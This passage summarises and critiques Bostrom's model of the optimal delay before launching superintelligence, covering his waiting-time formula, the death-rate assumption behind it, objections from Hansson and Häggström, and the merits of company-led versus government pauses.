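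Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today, $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, $m_0$ the yearly death rate now, and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. The best delay in years is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his figures give a wait of about eight months. If the risk falls by half each year, the wait is about two and a half years. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because waiting achieves too little.

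His yearly death rate of 2.5% makes waiting look harmful. He gets it by assuming that people face the same risk of death every year and live another 40 years on average. But the world's population is fairly young, and only about 0.73% of people die each year. Using that figure in the formula raises the eight-month wait to nearly 12 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, the short delays in this model depend heavily on the high death rate.

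These calculations treat the certain loss of 60 million people as equal to a 0.73% chance of losing everyone. Hansson points out that this kind of averaging makes most sense for decisions such as seat belt rules, where luck evens out over many accidents. Luck cannot even out after extinction, so a government could reasonably accept a delay in return for a smaller reduction in risk than the calculations require. Bostrom tries one form of greater caution, giving less weight to extra years in an already long life, and gets somewhat longer delays.

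An average also hides conflicts between people. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. Considering only their own survival, they should want a year's delay if it reduces the risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. A very old person with a 10% chance of dying that year would need a reduction of about 10 points. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A company has no right to settle this conflict for everyone, so the harm from delay is a better argument against a long pause than against a public decision.

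Critics think Bostrom's approach leaves out too much. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view.

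He also disagrees with most pause campaigners about timing. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends building it quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A government that followed this advice would allow training and restrict use, but the system could still be stolen or used inside the company. Competition would also be at its most intense, so it would be especially hard for one company to maintain the pause alone.

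Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading developer because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government's pause could go on indefinitely, because officials might postpone the restart each time the date approached, especially if few of them were old or sick enough to lose much by waiting. Legislators could make this less likely by having the pause expire every year or two unless they voted to renew it.
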